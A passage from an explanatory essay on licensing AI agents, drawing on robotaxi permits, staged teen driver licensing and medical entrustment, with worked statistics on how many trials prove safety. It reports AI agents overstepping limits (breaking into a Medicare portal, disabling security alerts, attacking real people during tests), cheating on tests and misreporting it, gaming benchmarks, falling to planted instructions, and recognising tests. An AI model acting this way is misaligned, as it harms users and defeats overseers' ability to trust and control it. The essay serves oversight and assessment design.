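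Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September under ordinary minicab licences, which require a human driver, rather than under the scheme (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had hoped to start a London service by September. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that the company still lacks a permit and will now probably launch in 2027.

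Local consent raises questions that no driving test covers. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses congestion, accessibility and the jobs of taxi drivers alongside road danger. Transport for London can refuse consent to a driverless service but can't license or manage one, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. The mayor wants more control, including a possible cap on the number of vehicles, which would limit even robotaxis that drive perfectly.

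### California's permits and the end of Cruise

California has more experience approving self-driving cars in stages. In September 2014, it began to require a permit for testing them on public roads (Kopytoff, 2014, *Will we need a learner's permit for self-driving cars?*). Its Department of Motor Vehicles now issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. A company can use its record at one stage to apply for the next.

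Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had reached the last stage in San Francisco when a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of its cars on 2 October 2023. The car braked but ran her over. According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026), the software failed to detect that she was trapped underneath, started to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then submitted a crash report that left out the dragging. The state suspended Cruise's permits that month, the chief executive resigned, and General Motors later shut the business down.

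The staged permits had not revealed this fault. Most people would know, without being tested, to stay still after hitting someone and losing sight of them. Bauranov shows that the fault was not unique to Cruise. Eight months later a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along the street, scraping five parked vehicles. The suspension took Cruise's cars off the road but did not correct the same behaviour in other companies' cars. Bauranov wants American regulators to be able to order every operator to test for a dangerous behaviour once one company's cars have shown it, as aviation regulators do with unsafe aircraft.

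The omission from the crash report is more troubling for licensing, because a regulator can act on what happens after approval only if it finds out, and the company holds the cameras and logs. Britain's Act lets the transport secretary demand information from companies, but officials still have to know what to ask for.

In November 2026 California restricted Waymo's licence without withdrawing it. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction zone on a freeway on 5 November, and another had tried to get past a rolling police blockade. On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", until the company could show it had corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States but kept running on city streets. The company had recalled 3,900 cars in June over a software fault that could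 lead them into closed construction zones, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. The November incidents suggest that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

Human learners do not have to prove they can recognise a closed road. More than a decade after Sivak and Schoettle warned about flooded roads and power lines, the most experienced driverless fleet in the United States still has some failures of that kind.

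### How many miles are enough?

These failures have to be weighed against a good overall record. In Waymo's latest comparison, which covers 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than the estimate for average human drivers over the same distance in the cities where it operates. The study is observational, and Waymo chose the benchmark and carried out the analysis. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, looked at insurance claims instead and found 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. It also relied on Waymo's data, but claims come from people with a financial reason to report a crash.

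Gaps this large are hard to explain by the choice of benchmark alone, so Waymo's cars probably cause fewer injuries than average drivers would on the same streets. This doesn't show that they meet the British standard, because a careful and competent driver is better than average. It also doesn't show that another company's cars, or Waymo's cars in a new city, would be as safe.

Deaths are much harder to measure because they are so rare. The problem is easiest to see with a perfect record. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 5 percent:

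(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet had no higher a death rate, its cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

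Bauranov reports that Waymo had logged 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026, and calls this somewhat better than the human rate, which was 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. Waymo's rate works out to 1.0, but with so few deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from far below the human rate to 3.1, nearly three times as high. Waymo has had enough injury crashes, however, to support a firm conclusion about its injury rate.

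The calculation also holds only if the driver stays the same. Software updates can change how every car in the fleet behaves, and there is no agreed rule for how many of the old miles should count towards the new version. If none of them counted, a company that improved its software every few months would never drive enough miles to prove that any version was safe.

Liu and colleagues built their simulator to get around this problem, and reported in 2025 that about 3,500 simulated laps of a test route were enough to estimate Autoware's crash rate. A good system would take longer to measure because it crashes less often. The method also depends on knowing how often each dangerous situation arises on real roads, which traffic researchers can learn from years of crash records and recordings of ordinary driving.

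The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, although their failures are often less serious. The Amazon scheme promotes an agent on a record of 50 actions. Even if all 50 succeed, the agent's failure rate could still be almost 6 percent, or about one action in 17. To show that a travel agent books the wrong date less than once in 200 trips, a tester would need about 600 trips without a wrong date. For large payments, a bank might want a failure rate below one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 payments without a failure to show. Software can run 30,000 simulated payments far more quickly than a car can drive 275 million miles, so testers could gather this evidence if the simulated payments resemble real ones.

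### From roads to software

Much of this legal structure would transfer easily to AI agents. A licence could name the tasks, settings and autonomy level it covers, just as a British authorisation for a self-driving car must name locations and circumstances. It could also require a company with enough money and competence to answer for the agent. An authority that can ban a fleet from freeways but leave it on city streets does not have to choose between full permission and a shutdown. Similarly, an agent that mishandled large refunds could lose the power to issue them but still answer routine enquiries.

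The test itself is harder to transfer to general agents. Driving is one task with a fairly stable set of rules and manoeuvres, so Liu and colleagues could choose 14 competencies whose crash types account for 63 percent of reported crashes in the surrounding county. Nobody could draw up a comparable list for a general agent that might book a hotel and then rewrite a company's payroll software. *Regulating Autonomous Systems*, by London and Danks, argues that even for cars, autonomy means coping with situations that the designers could not specify in advance. A general agent meets far more of these situations, and people can also write messages and web pages to mislead it.

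A car also stays on the road network even when it drives badly, whereas a software agent can move into systems it was not meant to use. An exam on research skills would not have shown that an OpenAI agent would break into Australia's Medicare portal when it could not get the data it was looking for. Testing a software agent therefore means giving it tools and obstacles and watching whether it goes beyond its task. The examiner also has to allow for models that can recognise when they are being tested.

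Self-driving cars can also be compared with human drivers. Everyone has some idea of a careful and competent driver, and governments and insurers have counted crashes for decades. For many office tasks, nobody has recorded how often a careful and competent person gets them wrong. Where such records exist, a comparison with people can still hide failures peculiar to machines, as Bauranov warns about cars. An agent might make fewer mistakes than a human clerk but make the same mistake at once in every office that uses it.

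These differences favour licences for narrow jobs over licences for general agents. A company that processes refunds knows roughly what requests arrive, how often its staff make mistakes and what each mistake costs. It could give an examiner a human error rate to compare with the agent's, and thousands of realistic cases, including rare requests and dishonest ones.

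## Age limits and staged licences for people

Even a good test of refund processing would show only how an agent handles the kinds of request the examiner thought to include. Licensing authorities have the same problem with human drivers and deal with it partly by refusing to license children, however well they drive.

In 2016, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, responded to people who thought a road test should be enough to certify a driverless car. He argued that getting a driving licence requires being 16 as well as passing the test. A 12-year-old who handles a car superbly and knows every traffic rule still can't have one, and Koopman knew of no American state that would even let her practise on public roads with an adult beside her. She lacks maturity, by which he meant the judgement to notice when something is wrong, keep out of dangerous situations,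 improvise, and allow for other people's bad driving. A test lasting a few minutes reveals little of this judgement. His later version of the argument, *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), adds that companies need different evidence once they remove the safety driver, because nobody is then left to deal with strange events.

### What an age limit does

An age limit is easy to enforce, since an official only has to check a birth certificate, and no one can meet it sooner by studying. Age also helps predict risk. People grow up in broadly similar ways, so the crash records of earlier 16-year-olds are evidence about the next one. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, cite figures showing that 16-year-olds crash twice as often per mile as 18- and 19-year-olds, and ten times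 as often as drivers aged 30 to 59. But part of that gap comes from inexperience, and reaching a minimum age doesn't give anyone driving experience.

The limit is also wrong for many individuals, since it keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets reckless 17-year-olds drive. In Arkansas, parents can request a waiver that lets their child drive alone before 16 (Porter, Miller and colleagues, 2018, *Is a driver's license age waiver worth a teen's life?*). A waiver replaces a crude rule with a judgement about one person, but the parent may request it just to avoid driving the child to school. A developer that vouched for the maturity of its own agent would have a similar conflict of interest.

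### Staged licences for new drivers

Most American states now combine the age limit with graduated driver licensing, which has three stages. A learner drives only with an experienced adult. After some months she gets a restricted licence and may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence removes those limits.

Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of such programmes, most of them American, for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In the five studies that measured all crashes per head of population, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5 percent in the first year, with a range of 8 to 27 percent. Every study found some improvement, but the reviewers consider the designs weak. The studies compared whole populations before and after a law changed, or places with and without such a law, often with little information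 about how strict enforcement was. The programmes and results also varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one estimate or say which restrictions helped most.

*Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16-19 year old drivers*, a 2011 paper by Masten, Foss and Marshall in the medical journal *JAMA*, also covered older teenagers, using quarterly records from every American state between 1986 and 2007. The fullest account of the results is in the dissertation behind the paper, Masten's *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (2011). Where the middle stage limited either night driving or passengers, 16-year-old drivers had 16 percent fewer fatal crashes than under ordinary licensing, and where it limited both, they had 26 percent fewer. But 18-year-old drivers had 10 to 12 percent more fatal crashes.

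The benefits still outweighed the harm. Masten estimates that special licensing rules for teenagers kept 544 drivers aged 16 to 19 out of fatal crashes over 12 years. That is about 45 a year, in a country where more than 4,000 teenage drivers and passengers died on the roads each year. Another national study, *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, found a larger effect. Fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30 percent lower under strong laws than under weak ones, though Masten thinks that study did less to rule out other causes.

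Masten thinks the most likely explanation for the increase at 18 is that some teenagers wait until the rules no longer apply to them, then start driving alone without going through a learner stage. California's licensing records fit this explanation. After the state introduced the scheme, fewer people got licences at 16 and 17, and more got them at 18 and 19. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes how little reliable data exists on when young Americans start to drive, so nobody could check the explanation nationally.

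### Do the stages build skill?

Masten found no sign that states requiring more supervised practice had fewer fatal crashes, as they should have if the learner stage worked mainly by building skill. In an analysis of all the teenagers together, a requirement of 50 to 60 supervised hours was associated with 11 percent more fatal crashes. Practice is unlikely to make drivers worse. Masten suggests that parents already give their children as much practice as they think necessary, whatever the law requires, so the rule may not change how much teenagers practise.

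By contrast, requiring learners to hold a permit for 9 to 12 months was associated with 12 percent fewer fatal crashes. A licensing agency can enforce this rule by refusing to issue the next licence early. The wait could help by postponing solo driving, putting some people off getting a licence at all, allowing more practice, or keeping an adult in the car during the first months. Masten's state-level figures can't separate these effects.

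Evidence from Ohio gives more support to training. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed people under 25 who first took the state's driving test in 2018. Only applicants under 18 had to complete 24 hours of classes, eight hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of practice, and hold a learner's permit for at least six months.

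| Age when licensed | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year |
|---|---|
| 16 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 130.5 |

The 16-year-olds crashed less often than the 18-year-olds, even after the researchers adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, test results and time spent as a learner. People who started at 21 to 24, nearly all without the training, crashed about as often as the trained 16-year-olds, which would make sense if growing up can partly replace training. But the youngest drivers also had restricted licences, and the study counted crashes per driver rather than per mile, so some of their advantage may come from driving less or at safer times.

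The gap between the younger drivers and the 18-year-olds was widest in the first two months and faded later in the year. Walshe and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 1983 trial in DeKalb, Georgia, where behind-the-wheel instruction cut crashes by about 13 percent over six months but made no difference after a year or two. Training probably gives new drivers an early advantage that untrained drivers later make up through experience. The case for limiting exposure is stronger, because keeping teenagers from driving at midnight prevents crashes at that hour whether or not they are learning anything. Temporarily barring an agent from making large payments would work the same way.

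### Trust by task in hospitals

Hospitals also let trainee doctors take on more work in stages, and some now decide this separately for each task. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed organising training around "entrustable professional activities", meaning units of work such as caring for a healthy newborn. For each one, supervisors decide how closely they need to watch the trainee. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* describes a common scale that runs from observing only, through direct supervision and two levels of indirect supervision, to acting alone. The same trainee may examine newborns alone but need a senior doctor in the room to resuscitate one.

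A senior doctor on a night shift may have to make such a decision on the spot. A committee makes lasting decisions, and in *Entrustment as Assessment* ten Cate recommends basing them on several kinds of evidence, including short observations, feedback from colleagues and tests of knowledge. Besides competence, supervisors look for reliability, honesty and a willingness to ask for help. These qualities are close to what Koopman calls maturity, and the committee judges them by watching the person at work over months instead of inferring them from age.

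*Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020), the largest test of the idea, collected committee ratings of 1,987 trainee paediatricians at 23 American programmes. By the end of training, at least 90 percent of trainees had reached the unsupervised level on only 8 of the 17 tasks, and 58 percent had reached it for common behavioural and mental health problems. The American accrediting body did not yet require programmes to base promotion on its own measures of competence, so a trainee could finish her three years and go into practice while her committee still thought she needed supervision for some of the work.

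A committee's refusal can also mean that nobody has watched the trainee do the task. *Comparing Entrustment Decision-Making Outcomes of the Core Entrustable Professional Activities Pilot, 2019-2020* covers 732 graduating medical students. Committees judged students ready for indirect supervision in 43.4 percent of decisions in 2019 and 60.1 percent in 2020, when the committees also had more workplace assessments. For five tasks, including obtaining informed consent, the committees had few assessments and judged few students ready.

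### Where the comparison with agents fails

Deciding task by task suits agents well because it avoids the flaw in the AWS scheme, where an agent that earned its tier by issuing refunds could also delete accounts. Some medical educators have adapted the idea to AI tools used in teaching. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, proposes judging a tool on its ability, its integrity (whether it is transparent and honest) and its benevolence (whether it follows ethical principles). *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, by Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), ranks uses by how much damage an unreviewed mistake would do. It places drafting teaching materials near the bottom and rules out letting AI decide alone whether a student passes.

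Patil and colleagues also explain how AI systems differ from trainees. Supervisors trust a trainee more over time because she learns from their corrections and remains morally accountable for what she does. An AI system does neither, and an update can make it worse without warning.

Calendar age is no help in licensing AI agents either. A developer could date an agent from the end of the model's training, from its release, or from the day a business gave it particular instructions and tools. Whichever date the developer chose, it could make a thousand copies of the agent or replace them all with a new version overnight. Models also don't all develop in the same way, so an examiner who knew how last year's models behaved at six months old would know little about this year's.

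A model doesn't mature with experience if its weights, the numbers set in training that shape its responses, stay fixed while it works. It makes sense to let a new driver use a phone once controlling the car takes less of her attention, but Sivak and Schoettle point out that a self-driving car doesn't have that limitation even in its first mile. An agent may keep notes from earlier jobs, but the notes can preserve mistakes as well as lessons. Its developer may also use its failures to train a better model, but that is a different model and needs its own assessment. During a waiting period, the people around the agent do most of the learning, because they find out how it fails.

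### What could replace age

Koopman proposed evidence of rigorous engineering as a substitute for the minimum age of 16. For software that people's lives depend on, he argued, a short acceptance test can show that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe, so an assessor also has to look at how the company built it. This would expose a careless developer, but it is less reassuring about AI models, because even a careful developer trains their behaviour rather than writing it line by line, and can't fully predict the result.

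The nearest equivalent of the learner stage would be a minimum number of supervised hours. Utah's staged trial of AI prescription renewals also begins with human review. But a company could log 50 hours in half an hour by running 100 copies of an agent, and supervisors might pay as little attention as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did. It would be better to count the decisions people checked and the corrections they made than the hours in which they could have caught mistakes. The licensing body could also plant a few errors to see whether reviewers notice them.

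The variety of conditions an agent has met is closer to what Koopman meant by maturity. A large total can include little variety, as Sivak and Schoettle show with a self-driving car that crossed the United States in 2015. It drove itself for 99 percent of the 3,400 miles, but the route avoided mountains, and they wanted to know what had made a person take over for the other 34 miles. For a refund agent, the conditions might include forged receipts, duplicate claims and a payment system that fails halfway through. Whoever lists the conditions will leave some out. Meeting each condition once also proves little. Even an agent that caught all ten forged receipts it met could be missing one in four, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

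Copies of an agent can build up experience much faster than a human trainee if the licensing body lets them share a record. If a thousand copies each processed 30 refunds in a day, they would complete 30,000, enough in principle to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 if none went wrong. A failure by one copy is also a warning about all the others. However, refunds from one quiet day are poor evidence about the week after Christmas, or about a new kind of fraud that every copy would miss. The copies also need the same model, instructions and tools, because otherwise a clean record on bookshop refunds could help to license an agent that handles insurance claims.

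Time since the last change measures how long users, attackers and reviewers have had to find faults in one version. But that time also accumulates when nobody uses the agent, and the websites and scams it encounters can change while it stays the same. A strict waiting period would also penalise a developer for fixing a security flaw, because the repair would restart the wait. Patil and colleagues want medical schools to record the model, settings and instructions behind each use of AI, and to keep checking it after approval. With records like these, a licensing body could at least tell which version produced the good results. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions should then erase less of its record than switching to a new model.

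## Applying for a certificate and testing the agent

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given a particular model, instructions, tools and setting. The developer first states which version of the agent it wants approved. A licensing body needs this information to keep a useful record of the version. An outside body issues the certificate, and the developer stores it with the agent so that other developers and agents can read it.

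### What the developer submits

The developer gives the assessors a working copy of the agent to test in private, along with an "autonomy case". This is modelled on the safety case, which aerospace companies prepare to show that a system is safe. Both kinds of case set out objectives, argue that the system meets them, supply the evidence and state the conditions in which the argument holds. An autonomy case concludes that the agent will behave at a stated level of autonomy and no higher.

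Suppose a developer wants a level 3 certificate for the agent that booked the trip to Lisbon. One objective might be that the agent never pays without the traveller's consent. The developer could argue that the payment tool stays locked until the traveller confirms, and offer as evidence the lock's code and the logs of 600 test bookings with no unauthorised payment. By the rule of three, those logs would support a rate of unauthorised payments below one in 200. The scope might be flights and hotels in Europe for one traveller, up to £600, so the certificate would not cover a booking for a school party of 40.

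The assessors then run their own private tests. If the agent behaves as the autonomy case describes, they issue the certificate. If it doesn't, they ask for a new version of the agent, a better case or both. A later change to the agent or its setting can invalidate the certificate, so the developer has to renew it.

Feng and colleagues think certificates would help assessors decide what to examine. For an agent at level 4 or 5, they could concentrate on its long-term planning, and for one at level 2 or 3, on how it decides when to consult the user. Feng and colleagues also criticise company safety frameworks that treat the ability to complete a task without human involvement as the sign of danger. An agent that needs a person's approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it by itself if the approval is a single routine click.

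### How much help does the agent need?

The developer still has to work out which level to apply for, and the assessors have to check it. For this, Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user stands by to help. The user may be a person or another AI agent, and logs the help given. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the tasks and a pass mark, *T*. Run the agent with no help. If it scores at least *T*, it is at level 5.
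2. If it falls short, run the tasks again with a user who can approve or refuse its actions, as at level 4.
3. If it still falls short, add more involvement in each new round. The user first gives advice and answers questions (level 3), then shares the work (level 2), then takes charge (level 1).
4. When the agent reaches *T*, use the logs to decide which level best describes the help it received.

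For example, suppose the pass mark is 90 percent and the travel agent gets these results:

| Round | Help available | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 72% | Below the pass mark |
| 2 | Approvals and refusals | 85% | Below the pass mark |
| 3 | Advice and answers as well | 93% | Pass, at level 3 |

An agent that needed the most help would go through all five rounds, which could be expensive. To save money, the assessors can start at the level they expect the agent to reach. If they started at level 3 and the agent passed, they would test it with less help at level 4. If it failed there, they would have their answer after two rounds instead of three.

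The result depends heavily on the pass mark, which Feng and colleagues leave open. With a pass mark of 70 percent, the same agent would reach level 5. At 95 percent, it would need more help than level 3 provides. Choosing the mark means deciding how much failure is acceptable. The number of tasks affects how certain the result is. If the agent scored 93 percent on 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent, and the assessors couldn't be confident that it had passed. With 1,000 tasks, the lowest plausible figure would be about 91 percent.

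The score also depends on who is helping. An experienced travel agent would save more bookings from failing than a tired employee. Very few testers in Anthropic's study refused a plainly dangerous command, so a test with an attentive helper would overstate how much protection human approval gives in practice. Assessors could reduce this problem by recruiting helpers who resemble the agent's real users.

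A more basic difficulty is that the assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate limits how much freedom it may have. The need for help depends on the agent's capability, but the developer can choose its freedom separately. If the developer switched to a better model that scored 94 percent alone, the evaluation would put the agent at level 5, even if it still consulted the traveller before every payment. An agent with a weaker model and an unlocked payment card could be placed at level 3 because it needs advice, and then spend money without asking for it.

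The result therefore makes more sense as an upper limit, like the capability rating in ExxonMobil's procedure. The assessors would need another test to find out whether the agent keeps to its level. They could refuse permission for a payment, or leave the agent's question unanswered, and see whether it pays anyway.

### Reading the code

Assessors can learn something about an agent's autonomy without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code that connects a language model to its tools and scored five features as giving lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of the features, the actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it, concern its possible impact. The other three concern oversight: whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps in advance, how often the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see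 what it is doing.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. Eight got the highest score for actions, generally because they could run any code, and seven got the highest score for human involvement, meaning the agents never consult the user. This method fits the certificate better than an assisted evaluation does because it directly assesses the freedom the developer has built in. It also takes few resources and can't cause an accident.

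The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But kappa for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to spot in the code. That is a serious weakness for licensing, since an assessor needs to know above all whether an agent can make payments or delete files. Human involvement is also hard to score. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click.

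Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when the agent runs, so it works best as a first check. If the code has no lock on the travel agent's payment tool, the assessors can reject the application before the agent accesses a bank account.

### An Autonomy Passport

*AI Agents* (2025), from the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, proposes a lighter process. Companies would have to register an agent in a federal system before release if it had advanced capabilities such as handling money, controlling devices or running code. The entry, called an Autonomy Passport, would record what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it for safety and whom to contact in an emergency. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have the power to suspend an agent quickly.

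Despite its name, the passport is more like a car's registration than a driving licence, because an official register can hold test results without anyone having decided that they are good enough. It could still be useful when something goes wrong. For example, if agents overran a website, its owner would know whom to call, provided they could tell whose agents they were.

The Center for AI Policy also wants a qualified person, such as a doctor or a grid engineer, to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. In those areas, no agent could go beyond level 4, however well it did in tests. Requiring approval would prevent some disasters, but it relies on people reading what they approve.

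### Starting from the human licence

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) suggest basing an agent's exam on the licence a person needs for the same job. They list what the human licence tests and work out how to test the same things in software. Simulators can replace tests of physical skill, but written exams work poorly for software. A person can't memorise every possible answer and has to understand the subject to pass, whereas software could store the whole rulebook without being able to apply it. Assessors should therefore test the software in situations where it has to use the rules.

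The next step is to list what examiners assume about human candidates without testing it. Airlines assume that pilots know passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, recognise a bad noise the first time they hear it, and want to survive the flight. Some checks on human candidates are unnecessary for an agent, such as whether the candidate is impulsive or too proud to take criticism.

Assessors then go through the relevant laws and ask when breaking one would be justified. For example, a drone that is about to crash should cross a forbidden boundary into empty land if it would otherwise come down in a crowd. Finally, they check whether the equipment was designed around human habits. Fisher and colleagues point out that no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. Similarly, a checkout page may be designed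 on the assumption that the customer will notice if a £90 room becomes a €900 one.

Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to write down what a system must never do, because instructions for people leave out the obvious. They want a minimum workload too, because an automated air traffic controller could prevent every collision by grounding all the planes. Similarly, a refund agent could avoid ever paying a fraudster by refusing every claim, so its exam should set a minimum share of honest claims that it must pay on time.

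This method shortens the exam for a narrow job. Unlike a human pilot, an autopilot used only at cruising altitude doesn't need to show that it can land. But the method works best where a human licence exists, and nobody licenses refund clerks or personal assistants. For those jobs, assessors could start from an employer's training, spending limits and audit rules, although employers write these to limit their own losses and may overlook harm to outsiders.

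### Beyond finishing the task

Most agent benchmarks measure how often an agent completes its tasks. Lassiter and Bent found no standard set of methods for evaluating an agent's other characteristics, so assessors would have to assemble their own. Following Fisher and colleagues, assessors could start with the behavior an employer takes for granted in a competent assistant: stopping when told to, staying within her authority, asking when she is unsure, admitting that a job is unfinished, and ignoring a stranger's note telling her to redirect a payment.

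To test the first of these, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill". The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The check is needed because an agent that agrees to stop may still be able to use its tools. An assessor might give the order halfway through a hotel booking, then look for an account that is still logged in, a payment waiting in a queue or a second agent that is still searching. The drill matters most at level 5, where the off switch is the user's only control.

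OpenAI tested whether its models stay within their permissions by giving them difficult or impossible tasks and recording how often they went beyond the target they were authorized to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when tested without the safeguards used in its public version, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but as with the clean driving records, how much a score of zero shows depends on the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

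Asking when unsure is harder to score, because an agent can ask too much as well as too little. Feng and colleagues list it among the open problems at levels 3 and 4. An assessor could give the travel agent several clear requests and one for "04/05", which means 4 May to a British traveller and 5 April to an American. Counting both missed and needless questions would stop an agent from passing by asking about everything.

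In some recent tests, AI models often failed to report honestly what they had done. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that the models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems, with clear rules for each task. All five took shortcuts that broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when researchers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they described their behavior as wrong less than half the time. Assessors therefore can't rely on an agent's own account. They could plant an obstacle, such as a hotel page that won't load, and compare the agent's report with the log of what it did.

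Planted instructions are commands an attacker hides in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The security company Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on a range of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the attacks succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL but only 2.3 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was 64.7 percent, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. Even 2.3 percent could be too high for an agent with a payment card, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

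Gray Swan also measured how often models gamed a test by finding a way to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google had the worst result on gaming even though a different Google model had the best result on planted instructions. A developer's reputation is a poor guide to a particular model. An agent's licence should require a minimum score on each test, as the AWS scheme does for safety.

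### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A good score is useful only if the test measures what people want. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica about a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The agent had found a pattern in the test data that let the program calculate each answer instead of looking it up.

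Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps that helped this happen. In the "requirement gap", people leave something they want out of the requirements, in this case that the database should store whatever users put into it. In the "model gap", the conditions assumed in testing differ from those in real use ("model" here means a picture of the operating environment, not an AI model). Here, the tests used predictable data even though customers' data would be unpredictable. Fixing one gap might not have fixed the other.

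To catch missing requirements, Lorica recommends that experts check how the developer turned people's intentions into rules, using a list of any assumptions added along the way. A second AI reviewer may not help much, because it can share the first one's misunderstanding. Lorica also recommends hiding some test cases from the agent during development so that it can't tailor its work to them. The private tests that Feng and colleagues propose could serve the same purpose in certification. An assessor could add a list of things an agent must never do, as Fisher and colleagues suggest, although people will always forget some.

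Such a list is hard to complete. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told one of the company's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the security monitoring system and switched the alerts off. Few examiners would have thought to test for that. Lorica advises putting important limits outside the model, in permissions and isolated environments. An agent without access to the alert settings can't switch the alerts off, however it reads the instruction.

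### Making tests more like real work

Developers can make tests more like real use by including the vague requests, missing information and surprises that agents encounter at work. Lorica compares this with medical devices, which manufacturers shouldn't test only with trained nurses if patients will use them at home. Lorica also recommends limited releases, similar to the supervised periods hospitals use for trainee doctors.

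OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, a separate model imitates their responses, using a snapshot of the original files and a record of what the tools returned. A licensing body could do the same with a travel company's old bookings, including awkward ones that an examiner would be unlikely to invent.

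More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. AISI gave agents access to the internet during a cybersecurity test, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went outside their task and used that access against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its testing. A licensing body that accepts working agents from developers would need similar protections from the start, as well as people on duty who could stop a test.

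### Models that recognise a test

A person taking a driving test also knows they are being examined and may drive more carefully than usual, but the test lasts less than an hour and they can't fake the ability to steer. An AI model can look for signs of a test throughout its work and change its behavior in response. In a recent OpenAI study, the behavior changed in an unexpected direction.

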